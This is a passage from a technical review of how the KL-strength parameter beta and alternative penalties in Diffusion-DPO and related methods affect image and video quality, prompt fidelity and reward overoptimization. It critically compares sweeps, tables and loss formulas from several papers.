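| 2,000 | 0.2313 | 0.2921 | 0.3752 |
| 5,000 | 0.2311 | 0.2916 | 0.3763 |
| 8,000 | 0.2312 | 0.2910 | 0.3751 |
| 10,000 | 0.2308 | 0.2903 | 0.3752 |

PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP score hardly change when beta is between 1,000 and 10,000, but all three drop at 500. On PickScore, the gap between the model at 500 and the next-lowest model is about six times the full range of the other five models' scores. The gap is about twice that range on HPSv2 and about ten times on CLIP score, the only one of the three metrics not trained on preferences. The table doesn't include SDXL before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether training at 500 made the model worse.

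PickScore and HPSv2 reflect both how appealing an image is and how well it matches the prompt, so neither measures image quality alone. On 1,000 prompts, Manujith and colleagues computed the FID between each low-beta model's images and those of the model trained at a beta of 2,000. It was 73.0 at a beta of 250, 61.6 at 500 and 50.0 at 750. They call these three models severely, moderately and mildly reward-hacked, and describe drastic changes in contrast, vibrancy and colour.

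This FID compares the images with another trained model's output, not with real photographs, so it shows that the images changed but not that they got worse. FID is also biased upward for samples as small as 1,000 images, and two batches from the same model would score well above zero. The increase in FID as beta falls from 750 to 250 is therefore informative, but the 50.0 at beta 750 may be mostly bias. "Reward-hacked" is an odd label for the model at beta 500, since PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP score all fell. That looks more like degradation than a proxy score rising at the expense of quality.

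*SIPO* (2025) reports a similar lopsided curve for Diffusion-DPO on SD 1.5, measured by HPSv2 after a fixed training time. The score was far below the pretrained model's at very small betas, peaked at a beta of about 1, and declined slightly at 10. These betas may be much smaller than 1,000 because the loss is scaled differently. If the loss sums the squared error over the latent and includes the factor of one half, a beta of 1 is equivalent to about 16,000 in the averaging convention.

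*Linear-DPO* (Li and colleagues) tested beta values of 100, 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 with its linear loss. On subsets of Pick-a-Pic v2, PickScore was highest at 250 for SD 1.5 and at 500 for SDXL. For SD3-M, a flow-matching model trained on part of the HPDv3 preference dataset, the score from the HPSv3 preference scorer was also highest at 500. In all three cases, scores were lower at both ends of the range. Like the *SIPO* sweep, this one used only preference scorers and did not measure prompt fidelity separately.

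### Imitating a different beta without retraining

The main purpose of *DeRaDiff* is to avoid such sweeps. If $p_\beta$ is the exact solution of the KL-regularized objective at one beta, the solution at another follows from mixing it with the reference:

$$p_{\beta/\lambda}(x\mid c) \;\propto\; p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)^{1-\lambda}\,p_{\beta}(x\mid c)^{\lambda}.$$

Manujith and colleagues apply this mixture at every denoising step. When the two models' Gaussians have the same variance, the result is a Gaussian with that variance and the mean $(1-\lambda)\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}+\lambda\mu_\theta$. A $\lambda$ of 0.4 makes the model trained at a beta of 2,000 approximate one trained at 5,000, and a $\lambda$ of 2 makes it approximate one trained at 1,000 by doubling the distance between the two means.

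This also offers a rough test of whether beta behaves like a KL coefficient in practice. Starting from the model trained at beta 2,000, the imitations of betas 5,000, 8,000 and 10,000 missed the true PickScores by 0.0002 on average. PickScore is a weak test here because the scores are so flat in this range that assuming no change would have missed by only 0.0003. HPSv2 is a slightly better test, with an average error of 0.0006 for the imitations and 0.0011 for assuming no change.

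In the other direction, doubling the distance between the means predicts that PickScore falls to 0.2296 at a beta of 1,000, but the model trained at 1,000 scored 0.2314. At 500, the prediction is 0.2243 and the actual score 0.2273. PickScore therefore fell less than the formula predicts, as one would expect if halving beta moved the model less than twice as far. This evidence is weak because CLIP score shows the same pattern at 1,000 but not at 500, and step-by-step mixing is itself an approximation.

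Mixing can also undo some of a low beta's effect on the images during generation, by pulling each denoising step back towards the reference. Setting $\lambda = 0.25$ makes the model trained at a beta of 500 approximate one trained at 2,000, and the FID between the two models' images falls from 61.6 to 47.1.

### A sweep in which people preferred the lowest beta

The only sweep here with human ratings at every beta comes from a different task, combining several reference pictures of people and objects into one scene. In *ContextGen*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX.1-Kontext, an image-editing model, to do this. The user supplies a layout image with the pictures pasted roughly where they belong. After the main training, the model tended to copy this layout too rigidly, sometimes leaving the background blank.

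Xu and colleagues corrected this with DPO, using the finished target image as the winner in each pair and the pasted layout image as the loser. The pairs therefore encode a known fault and involve no human choices. For the sweep, they trained a rank-256 LoRA (a small set of added weights) and otherwise kept the setup the same.

The quality evaluation used 20 inputs from each of two benchmarks, and each of the seven models generated an image for every input. Ten reviewers picked the two best and two worst images for each input. A positive score in the table means reviewers chose the model's images as best more often than as worst. The text consistency score comes from a model that answers about 2,000 questions on whether the image matches the prompt. The last two columns show how well faces and objects match the reference pictures.

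| Beta | Reviewers' score | Aesthetic score | FID | Text consistency | Face identity | Object identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.54 | 57.97 | 55.97 | 91.32 | 22.36 | 74.54 |
| 250 | 0.37 | 57.58 | 55.60 | 91.44 | 24.49 | 75.01 |
| 500 | 0.16 | 57.57 | 55.32 | 91.33 | 25.01 | 74.92 |
| 750 | 0.03 | 57.22 | 55.53 | 91.13 | 25.89 | 75.45 |
| 1,000 | −0.11 | 57.10 | 55.65 | 91.03 | 26.83 | 75.71 |
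| 1,500 | −0.43 | 56.69 | 55.70 | 90.35 | 26.88 | 75.91 |
| No DPO | −0.56 | 54.19 | 55.93 | 86.84 | 32.37 | 76.78 |

The reviewers' preference rises steadily as beta falls, and the aesthetic score rises too. The reviewers' favourite has the worst FID, but the model without DPO has the second worst and the best is at a beta of 500, so FID doesn't simply reverse the reviewers' ranking. The FID scores span only 0.65. Xu and colleagues distrust FID here, partly because computing it meant resizing images of very different shapes, which distorted them badly. The reviewers' ranking is better evidence of visual quality, though it comes from ten people and 40 groups of images.

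Xu and colleagues nevertheless chose a beta of 1,000 for the final model because it had the highest average of the aesthetic score, text consistency and the two identity measures, at 62.67 compared with 62.55 without DPO. That 0.12 gap is a weak reason to prefer it, and it depends on weighting the four measures equally. Reviewers rated the model at 1,000 slightly below the middle of the group.

### Prompt fidelity

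In *ContextGen*, DPO raised text consistency by 3.5 to 4.6 points at every beta tested. The choice of beta made little difference. Scores for betas from 100 to 1,000 lie within 0.4 points of each other, while the sampling error of a single score, with about 2,000 questions, is roughly 0.6 points. The lower score at 1,500 may be real, since a strong constraint would keep the model closer to its original tendency to copy, but it could also be chance.

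Lowering beta instead made the generated images less like the reference pictures. Face identity fell from 32.37 without DPO to 22.36 at a beta of 100. In one example at a beta of 50, outside the range in the table, a leather bag lost its distinctive look. The reference pictures are part of the request in this task, so the loss counts against fidelity in a broad sense, even though the model followed the written prompt as well as before. Measurements of text consistency and visual appeal alone would not have shown this loss.

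On SDXL, CLIP score is the only separate measure of prompt fidelity. It was flat at beta values of 1,000 and above and fell by about 3 percent at 500, where the preference scores also fell. CLIP score summarizes the whole image, so a drop could come from missing objects, extreme colours, or both. GenEval would help to tell these apart, but Manujith and colleagues don't report it.

Unlike the others, the earliest of these sweeps tests whether a lower beta helps a model adopt a new style. In *Margin-aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models without Reference*, Hong, Paul and colleagues (2024) propose MaPO, a loss that needs no reference model, and use Diffusion-DPO as a baseline. (This is not the Hong group that studied Janus-Pro.) They generated 1,000 pairs with SDXL, using the same prompt for both images in a pair but adding a Disney-style instruction before the winner's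 and a request for realism before the loser's. They then trained SDXL with Diffusion-DPO at betas of 50, 500, 1,000 and 2,500. If each run used the paper's usual 2,000 steps of 64 pairs, it would have passed over the data 128 times.

The result is a figure with images for two prompts and no scores. In the images of an astronaut in a jungle, details and lines increasingly merged as beta fell. Hong, Paul and colleagues call this a weak trend and interpret it as a cartoon trait. It could equally be a loss of quality, and one image per beta isn't enough to tell which.

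The second prompt was for a portrait photo and named a camera and several photographers. Even at a beta of 50, the image did not look like a cartoon. Hong, Paul and colleagues count this as a failure because the training was meant to impose the cartoon style on every prompt, although the result was faithful to a prompt that asked for a photograph. They attribute it to the mismatch between the reference model and the cartoon data. But if the reference model were the main obstacle, cutting beta fiftyfold should have helped a good deal more. They also mention the quality and size of the training set as possible causes. The learning rate and the length of the run could also have contributed.

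### A high reward on striped images

*GDRO* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of a low beta producing an excellent score but ruined images. It extends Diffusion-DPO from pairs to groups. FLUX.1-dev generates 16 images per prompt in advance, a program scores them, and the loss compares several at a time (six in the beta sweep). An image's implicit reward is beta times how much better the trained model predicts its velocity than the reference model does.

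GDRO's loss is lowest when the implicit rewards of two images differ by the gap in their actual scores divided by a temperature $\tau$, set to 0.05. This target is finite, unlike the one for a preference pair with a single label. If one image scores 0.5 higher than another, their implicit rewards should differ by 10. This requires a difference in velocity error of 0.83 at a beta of 12 and 1.67 at a beta of 6. A lower beta therefore holds the model less closely to the reference model, as in Diffusion-DPO.

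Wang and colleagues tested beta on two tasks, using LoRA training at a fixed learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$. The first was text rendering, where the reward measured how accurately a text-recognition program could read the requested words. FLUX.1-dev scored 0.58 before this training. At a beta of 6, the reward rose faster, reaching about 0.85 by step 100, but it did not reflect the damage to the images, which had visible stripes and were badly degraded. At a beta of 12, training was stable and the reward reached 0.87 by step 300, with good image quality.

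The second task used GenEval as the reward, and the order reversed. A beta of 6 gave better results than 12 without severe damage, raising GenEval from 0.62 to 0.85 by step 700, while a beta of 4 led to collapse. Wang and colleagues suggest that the second task needs a looser constraint because getting the right objects, counts and positions takes a larger change to an image than fixing misspelled text. That is plausible, but two tasks with two or three betas each are too few to test it. Both tasks also used an extra denoising loss on the best image of each group, and it was twice as strong for GenEval. That loss also protects image quality, and beta affects its balance with the main loss.

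Both rewards measure part of prompt fidelity, but the model trained on them directly, so GenEval is not an independent check in this experiment. When Wang and colleagues trained with pairs instead of groups, which makes the method equivalent to Diffusion-DPO, the GenEval score kept rising while more and more images collapsed.

To account for such damage, they introduce a corrected score:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = r\,(\hat u - 3) + 0.2.$$

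Here $r$ is the reward and $\hat u$ is an average rating from UnifiedReward, an automatic judge that rates images from 1 to 5. For text rendering, $\hat u$ averages the ratings for prompt alignment, coherence and style. For GenEval it leaves out alignment, because those prompts describe no fine details and the alignment rating kept rising even as details disappeared. The constant 0.2 only makes the graphs easier to read. For untrained FLUX.1-dev on text rendering, the ratings average 3.426, so the corrected score is $0.584\times0.426+0.2 = 0.449$. Wang and colleagues detected the collapse at a beta of 6 from their curves, where the corrected score soon dropped sharply while the reward stayed high.

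The corrected score detects a collapse but penalizes milder damage too little. Because it multiplies the reward by the quality rating, a large gain in one can offset a loss in the other. One competing model, trained by reinforcement learning, reached a reward of 0.954 with oversized lettering and few other details. Its corrected score was 0.481, above that of untrained FLUX.1-dev. Yet when 21 people compared images from four models, they picked this one as best for overall quality 8 percent of the time and the untrained model 33 percent of the time. For prompt alignment, the figures were 10 and 27 percent. The human comparison did not include the different betas, so the corrected score and a few sample images are the only evidence of their quality.

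A separate test of the temperature $\tau$ supports this account of what beta does in GDRO. The required error difference is the score gap divided by $\tau$ times beta, so halving $\tau$ should have much the same effect as halving beta. Training on text rendering collapsed at $\tau = 0.025$ and a beta of 12, which gives the same target as the run that collapsed at $\tau = 0.05$ and a beta of 6. But training did not collapse in the limit $\tau = 0$, where only the ranking counts and the target is infinite, so a large target alone is not enough to cause collapse within a few hundred steps.

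### Comparison with an explicit KL penalty

Reinforcement learning methods for image and video models often compute a KL penalty during training, and sweeps over its weight show the effect of an explicit penalty. *KVPO* (2026) varied this weight while training LongLive, a video generator. The table shows VBench's ratings for visual quality and semantic content, along with CLIP score, which the paper uses as a check alongside its reward measures.

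| KL weight | VBench quality | VBench semantic | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 81.89 | 70.10 | 32.01 |
| 0 | 77.42 | 65.96 | 30.31 |
| 1 | 81.21 | 71.19 | 32.23 |
| 3 | 81.37 | 71.33 | 32.27 |
| 5 | 81.44 | 71.45 | 32.29 |
| 10 | 81.30 | 71.18 | 32.17 |
| 20 | 81.08 | 70.84 | 32.10 |

As with SDXL, the results stay roughly level over a wide range of weights and then drop steeply at the weak end, where both visual quality and prompt fidelity fall. Every positive weight improves both measures of prompt fidelity over the untrained model but slightly lowers visual quality.

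With an explicit KL penalty, a weight of zero means training maximizes the reward without constraint. In Diffusion-DPO, a beta of zero instead removes the gradient, so a sweep that went low enough would return to the untrained model's scores. The *SIPO* sweep did not go that low, since its smallest betas gave results far below the untrained model's.

*Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models* (2026) found no consistent benefit from strengthening even an explicit KL penalty. It tested coefficients of $10^{-4}$, $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-2}$ on the image model Z-Image under four reward settings. With GenEval as the reward, larger coefficients improved sharpness and scores on DPG-Bench, which uses long prompts. With PickScore or HPSv2.1 as the reward, they did not increase the reward and improved quality only unevenly.

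*Flow-GRPO* (2025) trained SD3.5-M with and without a KL penalty. Without it, image quality and diversity got much worse. With a suitable penalty, the model reached the same high reward and kept its image quality, but needed longer training. The paper concludes that a KL penalty is not equivalent to stopping early. Whether the same holds for beta in Diffusion-DPO is an open question.

Two further experiments show the trade-off between reward and fidelity. *MIRA* (2025) optimizes images as they are generated, without changing the model's weights. When it rewarded dark images on prompts naming 45 animals, lowering beta raised the reward and lowered the CLIP score, averaged over five seeds. *SHIFT* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a video model with real videos as the anchor instead of a reference model, and divided the rewards by beta. Among beta values of 1, 10 and 100, low ones made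 the reward rise faster, but VBench's scores for appearance and motion then fell. Both methods use beta in a different formula from Diffusion-DPO's, so the numbers don't carry over.

### One training budget for every beta

A sweep that gives each beta the same number of steps compares runs at different stages of convergence. Kruzhilov calculates that, for betas well above the tolerance, the number of steps plain gradient descent needs to reach the stopping point described earlier is inversely proportional to beta. If the run at a beta of 5,000 needs 1,000 steps, the run at 500 needs about 10,000. Stopping both after 1,000 steps would make the lower beta look safer than it is, because its run would not have converged. Adam weakens this effect, as described earlier, but each beta still needs a different number of steps.

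The experiments confirm that the stopping point matters. In *SIPO*, the scores of ordinary Diffusion-DPO on SD 1.5 fluctuated a lot and dropped noticeably after 4,000 steps, so the best beta could well depend on whether the sweep stops before or after that drop. The FLUX.1-dev runs in the previous section showed that the learning rate also matters, so a sweep at a single rate can't show whether a beta is bad in general or only at that rate.

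The evaluation methods are another weakness. Manujith et al. and Li et al. trained on Pick-a-Pic and scored the results with PickScore, which was trained on the same human preferences. GDRO was evaluated with the same reward it was trained on. PickScore can still be useful, since it did detect the damage to SDXL at a beta of 500, but it is likely to be least reliable for flaws that the annotators also overlooked. None of the sweeps of ordinary Diffusion-DPO described here includes GenEval, DPG-Bench or human ratings of prompt fidelity at each beta, and the reviewers in *ContextGen* judged only quality.

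The *DeRaDiff*, *ContextGen* and *GDRO* sweeps also give results for only one training run per beta. This matters little for the large drops but a great deal on the plateau, where differences of 0.0001 in PickScore decide which beta is "best". None of these papers reports how far each model moved from the reference, so equal scores at betas of 1,000 and 10,000 could come from models that moved equally far or from different models that happen to score alike.

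Finally, the sweeps had purposes other than measuring the effect of beta. *SIPO* and the MaPO paper swept Diffusion-DPO as a baseline to show that their own methods perform better, so there was little incentive to tune the learning rate or number of steps separately at each beta. Li et al. and Xu et al. wanted a good setting for their own methods and had no need to explore beta values where those methods fail.

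### Is there a best beta?

Most of the sweeps have a best value inside the range they tested, but not the same one:

| Sweep | Betas | Best for appeal or image quality | Best for prompt fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manujith and colleagues, SDXL | 500 to 10,000 | 1,000 (PickScore), 2,000 (HPSv2) | 5,000, but flat from 1,000 |
| *SIPO*, SD 1.5 | very small to 10 | about 1 | not measured separately |
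| Li and colleagues, SD 1.5 | 100 to 2,000 | 250 | not measured separately |
| Li and colleagues, SDXL and SD3-M | 100 to 2,000 | 500 | not measured separately |
| Xu and colleagues, FLUX.1-Kontext | 100 to 1,500 | 100, the lowest tested | 250, but nearly flat |
| Wang and colleagues, text rendering | 6 and 12 | 12 | 12, for legible text |
| Wang and colleagues, GenEval | 4, 6 and 12 | 6 | 6 |

Absolute values of beta can't be compared across papers, because the losses and units differ. Li and colleagues' best beta for SDXL is the value at which Manujith and colleagues found clear damage, but Li's group used a linear loss and Manujith's the standard one. The shape of the curves is more consistent, in that a beta that is too low can ruin the model, while one that is somewhat too high only misses a small improvement. On SDXL, PickScore falls by 0.0006 when beta is raised from 1,000 to 10,000,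 and by 0.0041 when it is lowered from 1,000 to 500. SD 1.5 in *SIPO* and LongLive in *KVPO* show the same asymmetry.

*ContextGen* is the main exception, since quality kept improving down to the lowest beta in the reviewers' test. This is probably because its preference pairs target a specific fault of the reference model, its tendency to paste. A weak constraint helps by letting the model move away from that fault, but the same movement harms what the reference did well, which was keeping faces recognizable. Wang and colleagues explain their two tasks similarly, as the one that required a larger change from the reference did better with the lower beta. If this is right, the best beta depends on how much of the reference model's behaviour needs to change, and a value tuned on general preferences such as Pick-a-Pic may be a poor guide for a narrower task.

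## Other ways to keep the model close: changed penalties and changed references

Tuning beta changes only the strength of the standard constraint. Several groups argue that the constraint itself is the wrong kind, and each changes a different part of it. Their explanations conflict. One group thinks preference training makes the images too similar, another thinks it spreads the model's probability over too wide a range of images, and a third blames the reference model. Most of the evidence is that these methods score higher than Diffusion-DPO or D3PO, so any other differences between the runs matter.

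### Adding entropy

Shekhar, Singh and Zhang (2024), in *SEE-DPO*, argue that a KL penalty can't prevent overoptimization in diffusion models. In their view the pretrained model already generates too little variety, and staying close to it preserves that fault. They add a bonus for the entropy $H$ of the trained distribution, with weight $\gamma$:

$$\max_p\; \mathbb E_p[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\gamma\,H(p), \qquad p^* \propto p_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,1/(1+\gamma)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r}{\beta(1+\gamma)}\Big).$$

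The exponent $1/(1+\gamma)$ flattens the reference, which makes rare images cheaper to produce. The factor $1+\gamma$ also multiplies beta. In the example of the red cube on a blue sphere, these two effects pull in opposite directions:

| Objective | A: dull | B: well lit | C: sphere missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL only, beta = 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.033 | 0.967 |
| KL only, beta = 0.4 | 0.321 | 0.400 | 0.279 |
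| Beta = 0.1 with entropy, $\gamma = 3$ | 0.100 | 0.270 | 0.630 |

Raising beta to 0.4 cuts the share of image C from 97 to 28 percent. Flattening the reference then raises it to 63 percent, because C was rare under the original reference. An image can be rare because it is unusually good or because it ignores the prompt, and flattening makes both kinds more likely.

In an actual diffusion model, the bonus can't work as an entropy bonus at all. Each denoising step is a Gaussian with a fixed variance, and the entropy of a Gaussian depends only on its variance. The entropy of a whole path is therefore the same whatever the weights are. The term matters only because the loss comes from the optimum for unrestricted distributions. Writing $\ell_\theta(x)$ and $\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$ for the two models' denoising errors, the number inside the log-sigmoid becomes

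$$-\beta T\Big[(1+\gamma)\big(\ell_\theta(x^w)-\ell_\theta(x^l)\big)-\big(\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w)-\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l)\big)\Big].$$

With $\gamma = 0$, the method is Diffusion-DPO. As $\gamma$ grows, the reference's errors count for less, so the method moves part of the way towards training without a reference.

Shekhar and colleagues trained SD 1.5 with three methods, with and without the entropy term. They evaluated the models on 500 Pick-a-Pic prompts with five seeds. The last column is the average pixel difference (RMSE) between images for the same prompt, a rough measure of diversity.

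| Model | ImageReward | CLIP score | Aesthetic score | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | not given | not given | not given | 0.375 |
| D3PO | −0.209 | 0.261 | 5.050 | 0.246 |
| D3PO with entropy | −0.003 | 0.271 | 4.851 | 0.305 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.139 | 0.263 | 4.711 | 0.374 |
| Diffusion-DPO with entropy | 0.333 | 0.266 | 4.721 | 0.430 |
| SPO | 0.191 | 0.249 | 4.702 | 0.445 |
| SPO with entropy | 0.585 | 0.275 | 4.679 | 0.438 |

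ImageReward and CLIP score rise in all three cases. The diversity figures support the diagnosis only for D3PO, whose images are much more alike than the base model's. Diffusion-DPO matches the base model's diversity, and SPO exceeds it. RMSE also grows with contrast, so a high value can come from harsher images as well as more varied ones. In a study with ten participants, the entropy versions gained at least 6 percent in diversity but very little in prompt alignment.

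In long runs without the entropy term, D3PO and SPO both collapsed. D3PO's reward kept rising while its images became repetitive and noisy, whereas SPO's reward fell and stayed low. Diffusion-DPO did not collapse, which Shekhar and colleagues attribute to its training set of more than 800,000 examples; the other two methods used 4,000 prompts. It may also have avoided collapse because it learned from a fixed set of human choices, while D3PO and SPO trained on their own images, with a version of PickScore choosing the winners, and so could exploit the scorer's mistakes.

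The gains are hard to attribute to entropy, because the baselines kept their default settings while the new versions had both $\gamma$ and beta tuned. SPO's published beta is 10, but its entropy version used a beta of 0.1 with $\gamma = 3$, which cuts the coefficient on the trained model's log-probabilities 25-fold, to 0.4. For D3PO the coefficient fell only from 0.1 to 0.06.

Two sweeps on SPO don't separate the effects either. With $\gamma$ at 3, PickScore was high at low betas and fell steeply as beta rose. Shekhar and colleagues suggest that a high beta keeps the model too dependent on its starting distribution and slows training. With beta at 0.1, PickScore was high for every $\gamma$ above 1 and fell to about the level of plain SD 1.5 for negative values. But changing $\gamma$ from −0.5 to 3 also raises $\beta(1+\gamma)$ from 0.05 to 0.4, and Kruzhilov's analysis of the DPO gradient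 implies that it changes the size of the training signal too. The missing control is SPO without entropy at a beta of about 0.4.

### Fitting the optimum from the other side

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) make nearly the opposite complaint in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*. They say Diffusion-DPO spreads probability over too many kinds of images, which gives blurry or diluted results. Their method, DMPO, reverses the direction of a KL divergence.

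DMPO concerns the divergence between the trained model and the optimum $p^*$, which is separate from the divergence in the penalty. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) correctly describes the penalty in standard DPO as a reverse KL, with the trained model's distribution first and the reference second. Reinforcement learning on the original objective minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,p^*)$. Li and colleagues prove that Diffusion-DPO, when extended from pairs to many samples from the reference, instead minimizes a divergence with the optimum first. In that divergence, the trained model appears blended with the reference, as $p_\theta^{\beta}\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}^{1-\beta}$.

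The direction matters when the model can't match the optimum exactly. Suppose the optimum gives two good images a probability of 0.495 each and a bad one 0.01, but the model can only either put 0.98 on one good image and 0.01 on each of the others, or give all three equal probability.

| Option | KL with the optimum first | KL with the model first |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrate on one good image | 1.59 | 0.63 |
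| Spread over all three | 0.36 | 0.91 |

When the optimum comes first in the divergence, the spread-out option scores better because missing a good image is penalised heavily. This is called mass-covering behaviour. When the model comes first, concentrating scores better because producing the bad image is penalised heavily. This mode-seeking behaviour reduces variety. A model that could represent the optimum would reach it in either direction.

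DMPO's training loss applies this idea to one pair at a time. Let $u$ be the usual Diffusion-DPO number inside the log-sigmoid, $s=\sigma(u)$ the model's implied chance that the winner is preferred, and $\alpha$ a small assumed probability that the label is wrong:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DMPO}} = s\,\log\frac{s}{1-\alpha}+(1-s)\,\log\frac{1-s}{\alpha}.$$

The two outcomes in this formula are "the first image wins" and "the second image wins". They are not two kinds of image, so the argument about modes carries over only loosely. Two practical changes are easier to establish. The loss has a minimum at $u=\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$, which is 4.6 for $\alpha = 0.01$, so a single label no longer calls for an infinite margin. And the push on each pair changes from $\sigma(-u)$ to $\sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u)\,(4.6-u)$:

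| $u$ | Push under Diffusion-DPO | Push under DMPO |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 0.002 | −0.003 |

Diffusion-DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks badly wrong, whereas DMPO gives those pairs little weight and concentrates on pairs that the model has not clearly ranked either way. That could help when some labels are mistaken, or when one noisy draw makes a pair look worse than it is. However, DMPO's loss curve is convex only for $u$ between about −0.4 and 5.6, and outside that range Jensen's inequality no longer guarantees that the one-step loss is an upper bound.

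Li and colleagues also prove that DMPO's gradient points in the same direction as that of the original reinforcement learning objective, but only when beta is 1. They trained SD 1.5 with a beta of 2,000 and SDXL with a beta of 6,000. In the original objective's units, 2,000 corresponds to roughly 0.013 if the code averages errors over the latent and about 200 if it sums them, so the theorem covers neither case.

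On Pick-a-Pic prompts, DMPO raised SD 1.5's ImageReward from −0.15 to 0.54. The released Diffusion-DPO checkpoint scored 0.08, but ordinary fine-tuning on the winners reached 0.50. Against that fine-tuned model, DMPO won 67 percent of the time on PickScore, 53 percent on CLIP score and 50 percent on ImageReward. In a study with 100 prompts and 1,500 judgments, human judges preferred DMPO to every baseline, including the fine-tuned model. So DMPO is probably an improvement, but the experiments don't show that the direction of the divergence is responsible. DPO with the same $\alpha$ built into its labels would also have a finite target of 4.6, so comparing it with DMPO would isolate the effect of the direction. In the paper's beta sweep, scores rose and then fell as beta increased, much as in the sweeps of the previous section.

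Shekhar and colleagues wanted a less concentrated model, while Li and colleagues wanted a more concentrated one. Both changes raised ImageReward on SD 1.5, so a higher score is poor evidence for either diagnosis.

### Higher powers of the probability ratio

Zhang and Xiang (2025), in *Diffusion Preference Alignment via Attenuated Kullback–Leibler Regularization*, keep the direction of the penalty but change its shape. They build on chi-squared preference optimization, which adds the probability ratio to its logarithm. Let $z$ be the trained model's probability of an image divided by the reference's. Their method, xDPO, replaces the implicit reward $\beta\log z$ with

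$$\beta\big(\eta\log z+\gamma z^n\big).$$

The best settings were $\eta = 0.05$ or $0.1$, $n = 6$ and $\gamma = 1/6$ (this $\gamma$ is not the entropy weight). In theory, at $\eta = 0.05$, xDPO tightly limits how much more likely winners become but barely limits how much less likely losers become. To give an image an implicit reward of $10\beta$, standard DPO has to make it about 22,000 times as likely, while xDPO only has to double its probability. For a reward of $-10\beta$, standard DPO divides the probability by about 22,000, and xDPO divides it by $e^{200}$.

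The published pseudocode does something else. It uses the change in denoising error, $d$, and computes the implicit reward as

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\eta\,d+\frac{e^{6d}}{6}\Big).$$

Since a higher error means a lower probability, the exponent should be $-6d$. The wrong sign hardly matters if the code averages the error over the latent, because $d$ is then around 0.01 or less and the exponential is almost a straight line. The whole expression then has a slope of about $1+\eta$, so the loss is nearly the same as Diffusion-DPO's with beta multiplied by $1+\eta$. If the code summed the error instead, a $d$ of 0.01 would become 164, and the exponential would overflow.

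This changes how to read the ablation on SD 1.5, which reports median scores:

| Setting | Approximate equivalent beta | PickScore | ImageReward | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO, released checkpoint | – | 21.12 | 0.315 | 0.354 |
| $\eta = 1$, $n = 1$ | 2,000 | 21.53 | 0.643 | 0.357 |
| $\eta = 1$, $n = 6$ | 2,000 | 21.57 | 0.653 | 0.355 |
| $\eta = 0.5$, $n = 6$ | 1,500 | 21.70 | 0.702 | 0.355 |
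| $\eta = 0.05$, $n = 6$ | 1,050 | 21.69 | 0.737 | 0.354 |

The equivalent betas assume averaged errors and the nominal beta of 1,000 that Zhang and Xiang report. Raising the power from 1 to 6 has almost no effect. Lowering $\eta$ helps, but in this implementation that is nearly the same as halving beta. The largest jump is between the released checkpoint and the simplest version of xDPO, and it could come from retraining at a lower beta. For comparison, Kang and colleagues used a beta of 5,000 for Diffusion-DPO on the same base model.

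On HPSv2 prompts, annotators chose xDPO's images over Diffusion-DPO's 73.4 percent of the time. The final model and the checkpoint have the same CLIP score, so the gain seems to be more in appeal than in prompt fidelity. A comparison with ordinary Diffusion-DPO, trained with the same code at a beta of about 1,050, is missing.

### Penalizing losers that become more likely

In the Diffusion-DPO training logs described earlier, the error rises on both winners and losers. This differs from the usual account, given in *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, that each step lowers the error on winners and raises it on losers. In *Rethinking DPO-style Diffusion Aligning Frameworks*, Wu, Huang and colleagues found the opposite problem in D3PO, where losers became more likely as training went on. This happened with aesthetic score, ImageReward and image compressibility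 as rewards. They warn that such a model may produce more violent or distorted images.

Part of this rise is unavoidable. D3PO's samples come from the model itself, so their average log-ratio is positive for any model that has moved away from the reference. Half of the samples are losers, so the losers' log-ratio can rise just because the model is moving further from the reference, even if it increasingly favours winners.

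The remedy, RDPO, adds a penalty when the loser is more likely than under the reference. The sign in the printed loss would reward such an increase, so the intended loss is presumably

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,[\log z^w-\log z^l]-\lambda\max(0,\,\log z^l)\Big),$$

where $z^w$ and $z^l$ are the probability ratios for a single denoising step. Because the losers come from the current model, this acts as a partial KL penalty on the model's own output. In that respect it is closer to the original objective than the standard loss, which has no term that responds to $z^l$ on its own.

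Wu and colleagues make the penalty strong by setting $\lambda$ to 100. If beta is 0.1, as in D3PO, the loser's gradient is weighted about 1,000 times as heavily as the winner's while the penalty is active. *Diffusion-SDPO* and similar remedies instead reduce the loser's weight. The two approaches are compatible because RDPO's penalty switches off once the loser falls back to its reference probability, while the trouble in Diffusion-DPO comes from pushing losers further and further down.

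RDPO also changes how the method ranks intermediate steps, but one experiment tests the penalty alone. Wu and colleagues added it to three existing methods on SD 1.5, using prompts about animals and three runs per setting. Each column shows the score that served as the training reward:

| Method | Aesthetic score, without and with the penalty | ImageReward, without and with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
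| D3PO | 6.46 → 7.33 | 0.95 → 1.14 |
| SPO | 5.89 → 6.54 | 0.95 → 1.21 |
| TailorPO (another stepwise method) | 6.66 → 7.51 | 1.20 → 1.44 |

This is the cleanest ablation of any method in this section, and a separate plot confirms that the penalty limits the rise in the losers' log-ratio. But a higher training reward doesn't show that the images are better, and a stronger gradient could also raise it. In runs three times the usual length, D3PO and SPO collapsed, as they did in Shekhar and colleagues' experiments, while RDPO's reward, again the aesthetic score it trained on, kept rising. Training with the penalty also collapsed at $\lambda = 10{,}000$.

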